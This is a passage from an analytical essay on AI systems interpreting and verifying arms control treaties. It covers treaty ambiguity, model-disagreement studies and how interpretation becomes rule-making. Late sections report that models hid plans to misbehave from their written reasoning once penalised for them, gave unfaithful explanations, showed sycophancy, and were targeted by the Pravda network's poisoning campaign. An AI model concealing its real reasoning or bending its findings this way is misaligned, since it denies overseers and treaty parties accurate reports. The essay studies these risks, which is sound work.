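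In the article's design, the system would produce leads for human analysts to review. A state would be notified of any concern and the reasons for it, and would have time to reply in writing. If questions remained, the parties could use the consultations that Article V already provides. The article suggests a voluntary one-year trial using open sources.

This seems sensible for a convention with no agreed verification system, but AI would still be involved in interpreting Article I. To flag a laboratory for buying too much growth medium, the software needs some measure of how much a peaceful laboratory would buy. Whoever sets that level has begun to interpret "quantities". However, a mistaken flag leads only to a question, which the accused state can answer before anyone makes a finding.

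### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence would kill everyone and that governments should stop anyone from building it. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters write that they are not well versed in international law and offer it as an illustration. The current American government would be very unlikely to sign it. On 23 September 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government opposed any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The draft is still a useful test because it defines its terms in more detail than many real treaties do.

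The draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the draft also restricts earlier steps. Under Article I, parties may not "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI", followed by the words "as described in this Treaty".

Suppose a company writes software that divides research problems into steps and prompts an old model through them, and the model becomes much better at AI research. The company has not trained anything, and the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that training adjusts) are unchanged. The draft also restricts research into better methods of creating advanced models, but its definition of those methods excludes those that do not change a model's parameters, "such as prompting".

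If "as described in this Treaty" limits Article I to the activities that later articles restrict, the company has done nothing wrong. If Article I is a separate ban and the later articles only give examples, the software might well "materially advance" toward superintelligence. The draft's definition of dangerous AI activities partly supports both readings, because it ties their full scope to Articles IV to IX but also lets the new agency's work extend that scope. On the broader reading, someone must still decide how much progress is "material", and the draft gives no way to measure it.

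The draft leaves these judgements to people, in a new agency staffed by diplomats and technical experts. Any party may raise a concern, including about an ambiguous situation. The other party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, an Executive Council of 15 states can determine whether there was a violation, normally by majority vote. The agency's Technical Secretariat can propose changes to technical definitions, and one of its divisions may "interpret and clarify" the categories of restricted research. Its director-general may also make certain emergency changes, which lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. The draft does not put an AI verifier in the Council's place, but an AI in that role would have to apply the same words.

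### Counting the computation behind training data

Article IV bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in AI computing. The drafters' notes recommend numerical caps to prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language, but a cap can do that only if everyone counts the same operations.

Suppose a developer builds a new model from scratch. It spends 0.8*T* updating the model's parameters. Beforehand, it spent 0.4*T* having another model write the text that the new one learns from. Developers call such text synthetic data, and producing it can take a lot of computing. If only the updating counts, the total is 0.8*T* and the run is within the limit. If both count, the total is 1.2*T* and the developer has broken Article IV. Everyone agrees on both numbers, so the case depends on what belongs to a "training run". (Article IV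 has a lower limit for training that continues after this first stage, but the example does not involve any.)

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using gradient-based or other learning methods. No model's parameters change while the other model is writing, so on an ordinary reading the writing is not part of the run. One of the definition's examples supports this reading, since large searches for the best training settings count only if they "update parameters".

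But the examples also include reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from the results. Making the attempts does not change any parameters either, yet it would be odd to exclude them from a process named in the definition. A reader who counts the attempts can argue that the developer did much the same thing in two stages. The developer can reply that a different model did the writing and finished before the run began. The text therefore favours 0.8*T*, though not conclusively.

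The context supports both readings. The draft separately defines "methods used to create frontier models", and its list includes "data generation". The developer can argue that the drafters mentioned data generation where they wanted to cover it, in the restrictions on research, and left it out of the limit on computing. But the same list ends with "training algorithms" and "other training methods", and the word "other" suggests that data generation is itself a training method. The list also leaves out methods that do not change a model's parameters, so the drafters apparently thought of data generation as part of what changes them.

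The draft's counting rules do not specify which operations belong to a run. If a developer uses a less precise number format, the verifier must count either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. This closes one way of keeping the count down. When a developer reports a planned run, it must also estimate the "total FLOP to be used", where FLOP means floating-point operations. That phrase does not settle whether to count everything, because it refers to the total for the run, and what the run includes is in dispute.

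The treaty's purpose favours counting both the computing used to write the training text and the computing used to update the model. The preamble's stated aim is to prevent superintelligence by holding back advances in AI. The drafters write that they would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit computing instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. A model that learns from text written by a stronger model may become more capable than its own 0.8*T* of computing would suggest. If writing the text doesn't count toward the limit, developers can shift computing from updating the model to writing its data, and the limit will restrain them less each year.

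It is hard to say where this argument should stop. If training data counts because it carries capability into the new model, then the computing used to train the model that wrote the data, perhaps several times *T*, arguably counts too. A developer might also use the same text to train ten models, and the verifier would have to count the 0.4*T* toward each of them or divide it among them. The preamble also aims to preserve the benefits of safer AI, and the drafters chose to count operations partly because they are relatively easy to define and measure. They would be much harder to define and measure if the count reached far back into the history of the data.

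The verifier could also count only a share, *a*, of the data-writing computation. The total is then 0.8*T* + 0.4*aT*, which exceeds *T* only if *a* is more than one half. Suppose the developer threw away half the text because it was poor, and the verifier counts only the computation behind the text that the model learned from. Then *a* is exactly one half and the total is exactly *T*, so the developer is cleared, because Article IV bans only runs "exceeding" the limit. This rule is somewhat reasonable, but it isn't in the draft, so even a verifier that calculated precisely would be filling in the treaty's meaning by adopting it.

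The draft's wording favours the developer, but its purpose favours the accuser, and the Vienna rules do not rank one above the other. A rule requiring narrow readings would clear the developer. If states ever negotiated from this draft, the drafters' notes might count as preparatory work, and a verifier that found "training run" ambiguous could consult them. The notes explain why the limit exists but do not cover whether synthetic data counts towards it.

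Choosing the wrong meaning could have severe consequences. The draft presumes that AI development that breaks the Article IV limits without the agency's authorisation is aimed at creating superintelligence. Article XII then allows other parties, as a last resort, to take "Protective Actions", which may include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any such action must be necessary and proportionate, so a finding of 1.2*T* would not by itself justify an attack. But a government that wanted to act could cite the finding, even though it would rest on a disputed meaning of "training run".

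### Chips in the same place

Article V requires every "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared facility that the agency can monitor. The draft defines such a cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A networked cluster consists of chips that "either are physically co-located", have a fast enough connection between them, or work together on the same tasks. A set with a capacity of exactly 16 H100s fits neither the definition, which requires more than 16, nor Article V's description of the chips that may stay unmonitored, which requires less than 16.

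Suppose a university has ten H100s in each of two buildings, forty metres apart. The two sets run separate jobs and are connected only by an office network too slow to meet the draft's test. The university has a covered cluster of 20 chips if the whole campus counts as one place, but nothing to declare if each building counts as a separate place.

One of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip servers "residing in the same building". That shows that one building is close enough, but not that two buildings are too far apart. The drafters' notes give the definition two competing aims, to catch developers who split training among small sets of chips and to keep ordinary people from breaking the rules by accident. The university's chips are no use for a large joint training run today, but its technicians could lay a faster cable between the buildings over a weekend.

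The wording can also cover too much. Two companies might rent space in the same commercial data centre and install ten chips each, with no connection between them. Physical closeness is enough under the definition, because the draft joins its three conditions with "or". Read literally, the definition treats the 20 chips as one covered cluster, although neither company may know that the other is there. A verifier could avoid this by reading "networked cluster" as requiring a network, which would let a defined term keep part of its everyday meaning. The United States used the same approach to keep its armed drones outside the definition of a cruise missile.

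## How language models resolve unclear rules

Most of the evidence on how language models handle unclear rules comes from chatbot rules and campus speech codes, with a few exercises in international law. The models were not judging arms control treaties, and many were old by October 2026, so the figures are only a rough guide to how an AI verifier would behave.

### Disagreement within a panel of models

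In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five language models judge whether chatbot answers complied with 56 written principles. The principles were adapted from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023 to guide its model Claude. One requires responses to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". The answers came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The judges were mid-sized Qwen, Llama and Gemma models from 2024 and early 2025.

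In a sample of 1,000 conversations, at least one model on the panel disagreed with the rest more than half the time on 20 of the 56 rules, and more than 85 per cent of the time on two of them. One of those two required an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". Most conversations with chatbots have nothing to do with equality, so much of the disagreement was probably about whether an answer can comply with a rule by staying silent on its subject. An AI verifier would face this problem less often, because people would ask it only about activities relevant to the treaty, but a gap in the treaty would raise the same difficulty.

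He and colleagues measured the panel's disagreement on a single conversation using entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a share *p* of the panel gives one verdict and the rest give the other, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. A rule's score is the average entropy over many conversations.

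The researchers also tested how models read a rule when they aren't told how to interpret it. They took the conversations in which an instruction to read the rule narrowly and an instruction to read it broadly produced opposite verdicts, then checked which verdict each model gave with neither instruction. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad reading, some more strongly than others. The reading also depended on the rule. The models read "minimize existential risks for humanity" broadly, while most of them read a rule against toxicity and racism narrowly. An AI verifier that leaned the same way would tend to extend a treaty's bans to borderline conduct unless the parties told it otherwise, and how far it went would depend partly on which company's model they had chosen.

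### Where the 73 per cent comes from

Later work often reduces this kind of disagreement to a single number. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that different ways of applying one set of principles agree only 73 per cent of the time. The figure comes from *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) and is easy to misread because two separate experiments in that paper produced almost the same percentage.

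Clifford and colleagues started with pairs of chatbot answers, in each of which a person had picked the better one. They had a model write principles that might explain the choices, selected 30, and used them to predict choices the model had not seen. They compared two ways of applying the 30 principles. In one, a model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, it voted for an answer under each principle separately, and the researchers counted the votes. The two methods picked the same answer 73.4 per cent of the time.

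The other experiment compared six models, ranging from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to the newer GPT-5.4-mini, by having them apply individual principles to the pairs. When two models both classified a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. This figure probably overstates their agreement, because it leaves out the pairs where the models differed on whether the principle applied.

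A single model agreed with itself only 80.5 per cent of the time. About 20 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement between models therefore seem to come from instability that one model would show on its own, and only about 7 from differences in how the models read the words. Using the same model for every case would probably leave most of the inconsistency in place.

The experiment on combining principles is probably more relevant to treaties, because the Vienna rules do not fix the weight of each consideration either. In the test shaft case, two AI verifiers could agree that ordinary meaning favours the accused state and that the treaty's purpose counts against it, and still reach opposite determinations.

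### A score for disagreement

Dong and colleagues propose a simpler measure than entropy. Put one case to a group of interpreters, and let *x* be the share who give one of the two verdicts. If you pick two interpreters at random, the chance that they disagree is 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is never more than one half. Doubling it gives a score between 0 and 1:

*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

An even split (*x* = 0.5) gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If 80 per cent agree, *d* is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64, and if 95 per cent agree, it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. The score falls slowly at first as agreement rises above half, so a case that scores 0.64 may seem very unclear even though four in five interpreters agree about it. The ambiguity of a whole rule is the average of *d* over a set of cases, and it can be compared only with the scores of other rules tested on the same cases with the same interpreters.

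Interpreters can also be undecided. The researchers ask each one whether the rule permits the conduct and, separately, whether it prohibits it. Suppose a school bans students from using AI for homework, and a student uses it to quiz herself. An interpreter who answers no to both questions counts as half a vote for each side, so *x* is the average judgement rather than the share of interpreters on one side. If every interpreter is undecided, *x* is 0.5 and *d* is 1, the same values as when interpreters are confident but evenly split. The two cases can be distinguished because *d* is the sum of a part that measures indecision within each interpreter and a part that measures differences between them. A treaty body would want to see both parts, because shared indecision suggests a gap in the treaty, while a confident split suggests that the parties understand a term differently.

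The choice of interpreters matters just as much, because thirty copies of one model might agree almost perfectly and score near zero on a question that divides governments. Dong and colleagues saw a similar problem in early tests, when models told only to adopt an identity gave a narrow range of answers. So they had a model invent identities in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and write a short account of each one's values before judging.

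To check these simulated interpreters against people, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech, from platitudes about a welcoming environment to wording close to a legal test for incitement. They also paraphrased 20 real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy. The simulated interpreters ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The human and simulated rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This is a moderate match and covers only American campus speech. Diplomats from 189 countries would be much harder to simulate.

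The score still matched the human rankings much better than a model's direct ratings of how ambiguous each policy was, which matched them only weakly. In another test, built to expose the weakness of direct questions, a model's ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse of the score's order. An AI verifier may therefore be a poor judge of whether a term is clear when asked directly, and it is probably better to test the term by putting specific cases to varied interpreters.

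Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal, whose work Dong and colleagues describe, had a language model score the clarity of contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on events. If traders later disputed only one of two contracts, the scores would identify it about 75 per cent of the time. Treaty drafters might use a similar check before signature, although Hall and Paschal had to design their scoring guide specifically for these contracts.

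In four sets of public online discussions, more ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support across opposing groups, which goes against a common explanation of why negotiators choose vague words. In a separate British experiment with statements written by an AI mediator, ambiguity mostly turned strong agreement into mild agreement. Dong and colleagues allow that ambiguity may still help in diplomatic bargaining, where diplomats act under instructions and need a text that every delegation can accept.

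### Prescribing a method or rewriting the rule

He and colleagues tested two ways to reduce disagreement. The first keeps the rule unchanged and tells every model how to read it. They wrote twelve instructions based on methods American courts use. One was to read the rule narrowly and stay close to its text, another was to read it broadly according to its purpose, and the other ten came from more specific legal maxims. The five models then judged 5,000 conversations against the five rules they had disagreed on most, with each instruction and with none.

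For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Telling them to use almost any interpretive method reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few methods did so for the rule about benefiting humanity. Allowing fewer methods can sometimes increase disagreement, although the researchers reason that it can't. Suppose interpreters are equally likely to use each of three methods, two of which lead to a finding of violation and one to a finding of compliance. The entropy of their verdicts is 0.92 bits. If the parties ban one of the two methods that lead to a finding of violation, the verdicts split evenly and the entropy rises to 1 bit.

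Agreeing on a method also has a drawback, since the method may decide the case. The United States and Russia could have avoided their dispute over armed drones by agreeing in 1987 to apply every definition literally, but that would have banned the drones.

The second remedy is to reword the rule until different readers agree about it. The researchers prompted a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, with the twelve methods to act as twelve readers. They gave a smaller model a few hard conversations, and it proposed ten rewordings. They kept the one that caused the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. In another version, they trained the smaller model, rewarding it for agreement among the readers and for changing little of the text. They then measured the results on the 5,000 conversations.

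| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, speech and religion | "respect" | contain nothing that "violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
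| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions. A panel of twelve readers would score about 0.41 if one reader dissented in every conversation, and 0.033 if one reader dissented in about one in twelve conversations. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the revisions in the table.

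A treaty lawyer would probably notice that the first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something. The new rule is easier to apply because it demands less. A pancake recipe, for example, doesn't oppose torture, but it doesn't promote it either. In the test-ban treaty, the same edit would replace the duty to "prohibit and prevent" nuclear explosions with a duty not to carry them out, which would settle the case of the shaft in favour of the state digging it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their process makes judgements more consistent but doesn't guarantee that the new rule is what its makers intended.

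They also did not test whether the new wordings make different models agree, because all twelve readers were the same model. In related work, Clifford and colleagues discarded weak principles and rewrote doubtful ones using examples where those had failed. Agreement between the two ways of combining principles then rose from 73.4 to 78.4 per cent. Better drafting seems to help, but the two methods still disagreed on more than a fifth of the verdicts.

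### Ambiguity collapse

A panel at least makes disagreement visible, but someone who asks a single model usually gets one answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls it "ambiguity collapse" when a model is given a term with several legitimate readings and returns only one. This bypasses the arguments through which people would normally settle the meaning. The paper counts vague terms as ambiguous, but not words whose correct sense is obvious from the context.

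In 2023, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. School boards and courts routinely decide what such phrases cover, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ from them in scale, because one model can answer the same question for thousands of users. People also tend to treat a model's polished answer as final, whereas they might argue with a colleague's. And a court's ruling comes with named judges, published reasons and a route of appeal, which a model's answer usually lacks.

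The article is a conceptual analysis with examples, so it does not measure how often collapse happens. The experiment on narrow and broad readings comes fairly close to showing the mechanism. In the conversations He and colleagues selected, a model gave either verdict depending on which method it was told to use. Without an instruction, it still gave one verdict, although an equally well-established method led to the other.

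Gur-Arieh and colleagues list nine kinds of harm, several of which would matter to treaty parties. A model's answer may hide alternative readings or give borderline cases a definite label. The model may also apply its own values while seeming neutral. If people rely on its answer in later cases, that first reading can become the default. Fixing the meaning of a term may also break up a coalition that depended on leaving it open, such as the delegations that accepted a "veiled mention" of the environment in the test-ban treaty.

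An AI verifier has to decide whether a state has violated the treaty, so it can't just list the possible interpretations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose a meaning to be useful. But the verifier can disclose its choice. In the example of the developer who used synthetic data, it could report that the training run is within the limit on the ordinary meaning of the term but over it if writing the data counts. It could also give its preferred reading and the score *d* from a varied panel. The accused state would then know what to contest, and the other parties would know that the finding of a violation depended on a reading they had never adopted.

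### Models as international lawyers

Tests on international law suggest that models can produce good legal arguments but may not reason as judges do. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment at the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an invented case before a mock international court. Researchers anonymously entered written arguments generated by AI, which received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect. The judges praised their organisation and clarity but found their substantive analysis weaker.

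In their "Judge AI" test, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, precedent strongly influenced the model's decisions, while a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. Law students had decided similarly, but professional judges had not. GPT-4o was far behind the leading models by October 2026, and one model's performance on one type of appeal may not carry over to treaty verification.

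If an AI verifier did behave like this, the parties might welcome the fact that sympathy would not affect its decisions, because it would treat popular and isolated governments alike. But the governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency were lenient with South Korea partly because it had cooperated and the quantities of nuclear material were small. A system that ignored such circumstances would have decided that case differently, and if it also relied heavily on precedent, it would then have applied the same decision to Egypt.

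Models' answers also remain highly sensitive to slight changes in their instructions, according to *Treaty-Following AI*. It reports that some legal scholars therefore doubt whether a model's answer reliably reflects the ordinary meaning of a word. A lawyer could keep rephrasing the question until the model gave the meaning they wanted. For a treaty, it therefore matters who writes the question. "Did the state carry out a nuclear explosion?" and "Did the state prevent nuclear explosions?" are both based on Article I of the test-ban treaty, but they concern different duties. The parties could agree on a standard form of question, or require the verifier to answer several versions and report whether its verdict changed.

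### Applying the Vienna rules

*Treaty-Following AI* examines whether an AI agent could apply each step of the Vienna rules. Before acting, the proposed agent would look for treaty provisions that its plan might breach and consider the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, it would consult other international law or the rulings of a designated body. It would then rank the readings, estimate the likelihood of a breach, and refuse to act if that exceeded an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty might define.

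Under this procedure, an agent considers several readings before acting, which offers some protection against ambiguity collapse. An AI verifier could use most of the procedure but would need a different threshold. A one-in-five chance that a plan is unlawful may be enough for an agent to hold back, but it is a weak basis for declaring that another state has broken a treaty.

The article finds that the greatest difficulties lie in the evidence the rules require. Negotiating records are often scattered, and those for nearly all agreements sponsored by the Council of Europe are inaccessible. *Treaty-Following AI* replies that human lawyers lack the same records and do not always search thoroughly for the ones that exist. The parties to a new treaty could keep an official digital archive of drafts, later agreements and practice. For older treaties, someone would first have to find and release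 the records. Until then, an AI verifier might find a state compliant based on a reading that the negotiators had rejected, with no sign that records were missing.

Other international law creates the opposite problem, because so much of it could be relevant. As one solution, the article suggests consulting one body of law at a time, chosen at random or by reasoning, and stopping once one offers guidance. This would save computing time, but the order of the search could decide the case. In the test shaft example, a verifier that started with the genocide ruling would clear the state because no explosion had occurred, and would never consult a treaty that supported the opposite conclusion.

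States might also plant sources for a model to find. *Treaty-Following AI* cites 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian propaganda articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time. These were political claims, but a government could spread a legal claim in the same way, for example that most states consider very small nuclear tests lawful. Even without manipulation, a model may give too much weight to news articles and campaign reports because they outnumber official statements.

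The article replies that human researchers can be fooled too, especially if they use chatbots, and that agents could accept evidence of state practice only from an authenticated record. This would protect the documents a model looks up while deciding a case, but not what it learned in training. An authentic record may also contain both sides of the dispute, as Russia's protests about American drones and the State Department's answer were both genuine.

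Partiality is harder to remove from the agents in the proposal, because each one serves a government. When several readings are defensible, a government's lawyer would look for one that suits the client rather than for the best one, as a neutral judge would. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that states will want agents that take their interests into account, and suggests they might tolerate small differences in how each side's agents apply a treaty. It also warns of sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could lead an agent to assume unlikely facts because they favour its government.

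A verifier appointed by all the parties would not answer to any single government, so it should face less of this pressure. But a company in one party's country would probably have built the model, and other parties might suspect a hidden bias even if there was none. The article suggests publishing the instructions that an AI system receives. The parties would then need a way to check that the system in use was using the published ones.

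The last problem is that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. *Treaty-Following AI* reports an experiment in which legal scholars asked models about customary international law. The models correctly described how to establish a customary rule, and their answers looked plausible. But when the scholars pressed them on how they had reached those answers, the models turned out to have run a general literature search and relied on sources such as reports by non-profit groups, rather than evidence from states themselves. The experiment is imperfect evidence, because it relies partly on the models' own account of what they had done.

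The article also cites experiments in which cues in the prompt biased models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues. In other research it cites, developers penalised a model for writing down plans to misbehave, and the model learned to leave them out of its written reasoning. In some tasks a model has to write out its steps correctly to get the right answer, which keeps the written reasoning faithful to how it reached the answer. Legal questions probably do not work like this, according to the article, because a false premise can make a conclusion easier to reach. An AI verifier could therefore publish a careful opinion based on the Vienna rules after deciding the case on other grounds.

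One reply in *Treaty-Following AI* is that nobody can read a human judge's mind either. People trust judges who decide similar cases consistently and ignore improper influences, and states could test an AI system until they were satisfied with its conclusions, however it reached them. The main objection, which the article also gives, is that there are biological and psychological reasons to think a human judge understands legal concepts much as the treaty's drafters did, and there may be no such reasons for an AI system. The system could agree with the parties on every case they tested and still reach a conclusion none of them expected in the first untested case.

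## When repeated interpretation becomes rule-making

A verifier's decision in an unclear case settles only that case. But if it decides the next twenty such cases the same way, governments will plan around its answer almost as if it were in the treaty. International courts and inspectorates have already done something like this, and their record shows when interpretation starts to work as rule-making.

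### Applying a treaty, adding to it and changing it

Suppose a verifier hears four cases under the draft treaty against superintelligence. In the first, a developer uses three times the permitted number of operations without authorisation, and the verifier applies the rule and finds a violation. In the second, a university keeps ten chips in each of two buildings. The verifier makes "physically co-located" more specific by deciding that buildings within a hundred metres of each other are one place. In the third, a company trains ten models on the same synthetic text, and the draft has no provision for dividing the computing used to produce it. The verifier fills this gap by counting a tenth of that computing towards each model's total. In the fourth, a hospital without authorisation exceeds the limit to build a model that designs cancer drugs, and the verifier clears the hospital because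 the model seems harmless. This decision changes the treaty, because the draft has no exemption for harmless models.

Lawyers would call both the hundred metres and the tenth share gap-filling in the broad sense, because the treaty text states neither. The verifier could have decided only that these two buildings were close enough. Instead, it named a distance, which set a standard for every other campus.

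Lawyers are reluctant to admit that interpretation can change a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) reproduces thirteen conclusions that the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, completed in 2018. Under the conclusions, parties that agree on a meaning, or act on a shared one, are presumed to intend to interpret their treaty, not amend it. The conclusions also state that a power to amend a treaty through practice has not been generally recognized. The Commission had proposed such a power in the 1960s, but the conference that negotiated the Vienna Convention voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete it.

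States and courts have still come close to using it. The 1944 civil aviation convention does not appear to require a charter flight to get permission before landing on its way somewhere else, but governments have demanded permission for so long that lawyers now generally read the requirement into the text. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly allowed the death penalty. By 2010 all but two of its members had signed a protocol abolishing the penalty completely, and the European Court of Human Rights held that this and the states' consistent practice strongly indicated that they had amended the convention.

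In both examples, the states themselves had changed their conduct. A verifier's determinations have weaker legal standing. Under the Commission's conclusions, only the parties' own conduct counts as practice in applying a treaty. Statements by a treaty's expert body may prompt such practice or refer to it, but a state's silence should not be presumed to mean that it accepts such a statement. An AI verifier would not meet the conclusions' definition of an expert body, which requires "experts serving in their personal capacity". If an international organisation ran the verifier, its determinations might count as the organisation's own practice, which may help to interpret the organisation's founding treaty. So even a hundred unchallenged determinations could leave the parties' legal obligations unchanged.

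### The argument in four premises

The argument that such determinations would bind states in practice has four premises:

1. The interpreter must choose among readings that the text leaves open.
2. It treats like cases alike.
3. The parties adjust their conduct to the rulings they expect.
4. Reversing a ruling requires agreement, and those who gain from the ruling can block it.

If all four are true, the rulings work as rules whatever their legal status. The argument draws heavily on *Beyond Dispute*, a 2011 article on international courts by von Bogdandy and Venzke. They define judicial lawmaking as creating, developing or changing general expectations about how states should act and how they should read the law. They do not consider it illegitimate in itself, and they reserve the word "legislation" for the political process. According to Follesdal, they later criticise scholars who treat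 settling disputes as the only function of these courts and state consent as the only source of the courts' legitimacy.

Von Bogdandy and Venzke argue that judges do more than discover existing law. They cite the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who thought that applying a general norm to a case always takes an act of will as well as understanding. They also cite the philosopher Robert Brandom, who argues that each decision about how to use a concept helps determine its content. On this view, a judge who holds that a laser fusion shot is not a "nuclear explosion" slightly changes what the phrase means for the next judge.

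The argument that repeated interpretation becomes rule-making requires only that competent readers cannot prove to each other which answer is correct, even if one answer is. In a British asylum case reported in 2001, Lord Steyn wrote that a treaty can have only one true meaning, although he admitted that national courts would in practice have to settle disagreements about it. If he is right, a careful enough interpreter finds rules rather than making them. But a government that loses a case can still appeal only to another reader, who cannot prove what the true meaning is either. The argument applies only to hard cases, since no serious reader would clear a state that had openly tested a hydrogen bomb.

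International law has no general doctrine of binding precedent. The statute of the International Court of Justice lists judicial decisions only as a "subsidiary means" of determining the law. Yet von Bogdandy and Venzke observe that when one side relies on an earlier decision, the other usually argues that the earlier case was different, or uses it for a different point, rather than replying that it isn't binding. Even advisory opinions, which bind nobody, weigh heavily in later arguments. An AI verifier's determinations could build up into precedent in the same way, even if they are only recommendations.

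This premise is hard to apply because someone has to decide which cases are alike. Marc Jacob, whose work von Bogdandy and Venzke summarise, argues that precedents are no more determinate than the formal sources of law. The IAEA's governors could treat South Korea and Iran differently without admitting inconsistency, because the two cases differed in many ways. An interpreter who may consider every circumstance can avoid following almost any precedent, but this is much harder with one like the hundred-metre standard, where only a single fact matters.

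When a treaty term is interpreted repeatedly, the parties can start adjusting to the rulings they expect. The clearest example comes from treaties that protect foreign investors. Many promise "fair and equitable treatment", a phrase that at first gave governments very little guidance. In the early 1960s, after talks on the substance of investment law had failed, Aron Broches, the World Bank's general counsel, proposed setting up arbitration anyway. His slogan was "procedure before substance", and he expected arbitrators to develop the law as they decided cases, which they did. Investors and governments now expect any tribunal to treat arbitrary or discriminatory procedures as a breach. After its economic crises, Argentina found that this body of law left it little room to keep public order without risking having to pay large damages.

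Argentina had a strong reason to care, because domestic courts can enforce awards under the World Bank's arbitration system. Most arms control findings have no comparable enforcement, and a government that expects only embarrassment may carry on as before. Von Bogdandy and Venzke answer that courts can influence states without coercing them, partly through reputation. But they accept that a ruling makes law only if other lawyers and courts find it convincing. How much states adjust therefore depends on the treaty. Under the draft treaty against superintelligence, a finding could help to justify sabotage or air strikes, so a developer's government would have strong reason to pay attention to how the verifier counted operations last time.

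A verifier's reading of a treaty can be hard to reverse. A national parliament that dislikes a court's reading of a statute can pass a new statute, but the parties to a treaty normally have to amend it themselves. Suppose three states want to let a laboratory keep 2, 5 and 9 kilograms of some material undeclared, and a verifier reads the treaty as allowing 7. If any change needs all three states to agree, the limit stays at 7, because the state that wants 9 would block a lower limit and the other two would block a higher one. Any ruling between 2 and 9 would survive for the same reason. If two votes were enough, the states that want 2 and 5 could replace 7 with 5.

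More generally, if *q* of *n* parties must agree to overturn a ruling, it is safe once more than *n* − *q* of them prefer to keep it. If the parties must be unanimous, one is enough to protect the ruling. Disagreement among states can therefore give a court more freedom, as Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argue in work that von Bogdandy and Venzke discuss. Even a joint statement by all the parties may not settle what their treaty means, because the Vienna Convention does not make such an agreement controlling, as Zarbiyev (2024) points out.

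A state can still leave the treaty, but von Bogdandy and Venzke compare that answer to telling a citizen who dislikes a law that she can emigrate. A better objection is that states may not need to reverse rulings if a court that fears being overruled avoids provoking them.

### Does the threat of override restrain a court?

Researchers have studied this question most closely at the Court of Justice of the European Union. EU governments can override the Court's reading of an ordinary EU law by changing the law, often by qualified majority, but changing the EU's founding treaties requires every government to agree. Governments also send the Court written observations on how it should decide particular cases, which give researchers a record of what governments wanted before the Court ruled.

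Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla used that record in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints* (2008), which covers rulings from 1987 to 1997. They found that the Court was more likely to favour a position when governments with more voting weight supported it. They concluded that the threat of override influenced the judges, as did the threat that a losing government would not comply.

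Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell reanalysed the same data in 2012 and disagreed. They argued that the threat of override was not credible, because governments rarely agreed in the numbers needed to carry it out. The correlation may also arise because governments and judges both favour the stronger legal argument, rather than because judges fear being overridden. Carrubba and his co-authors defended their findings in the same issue of the journal.

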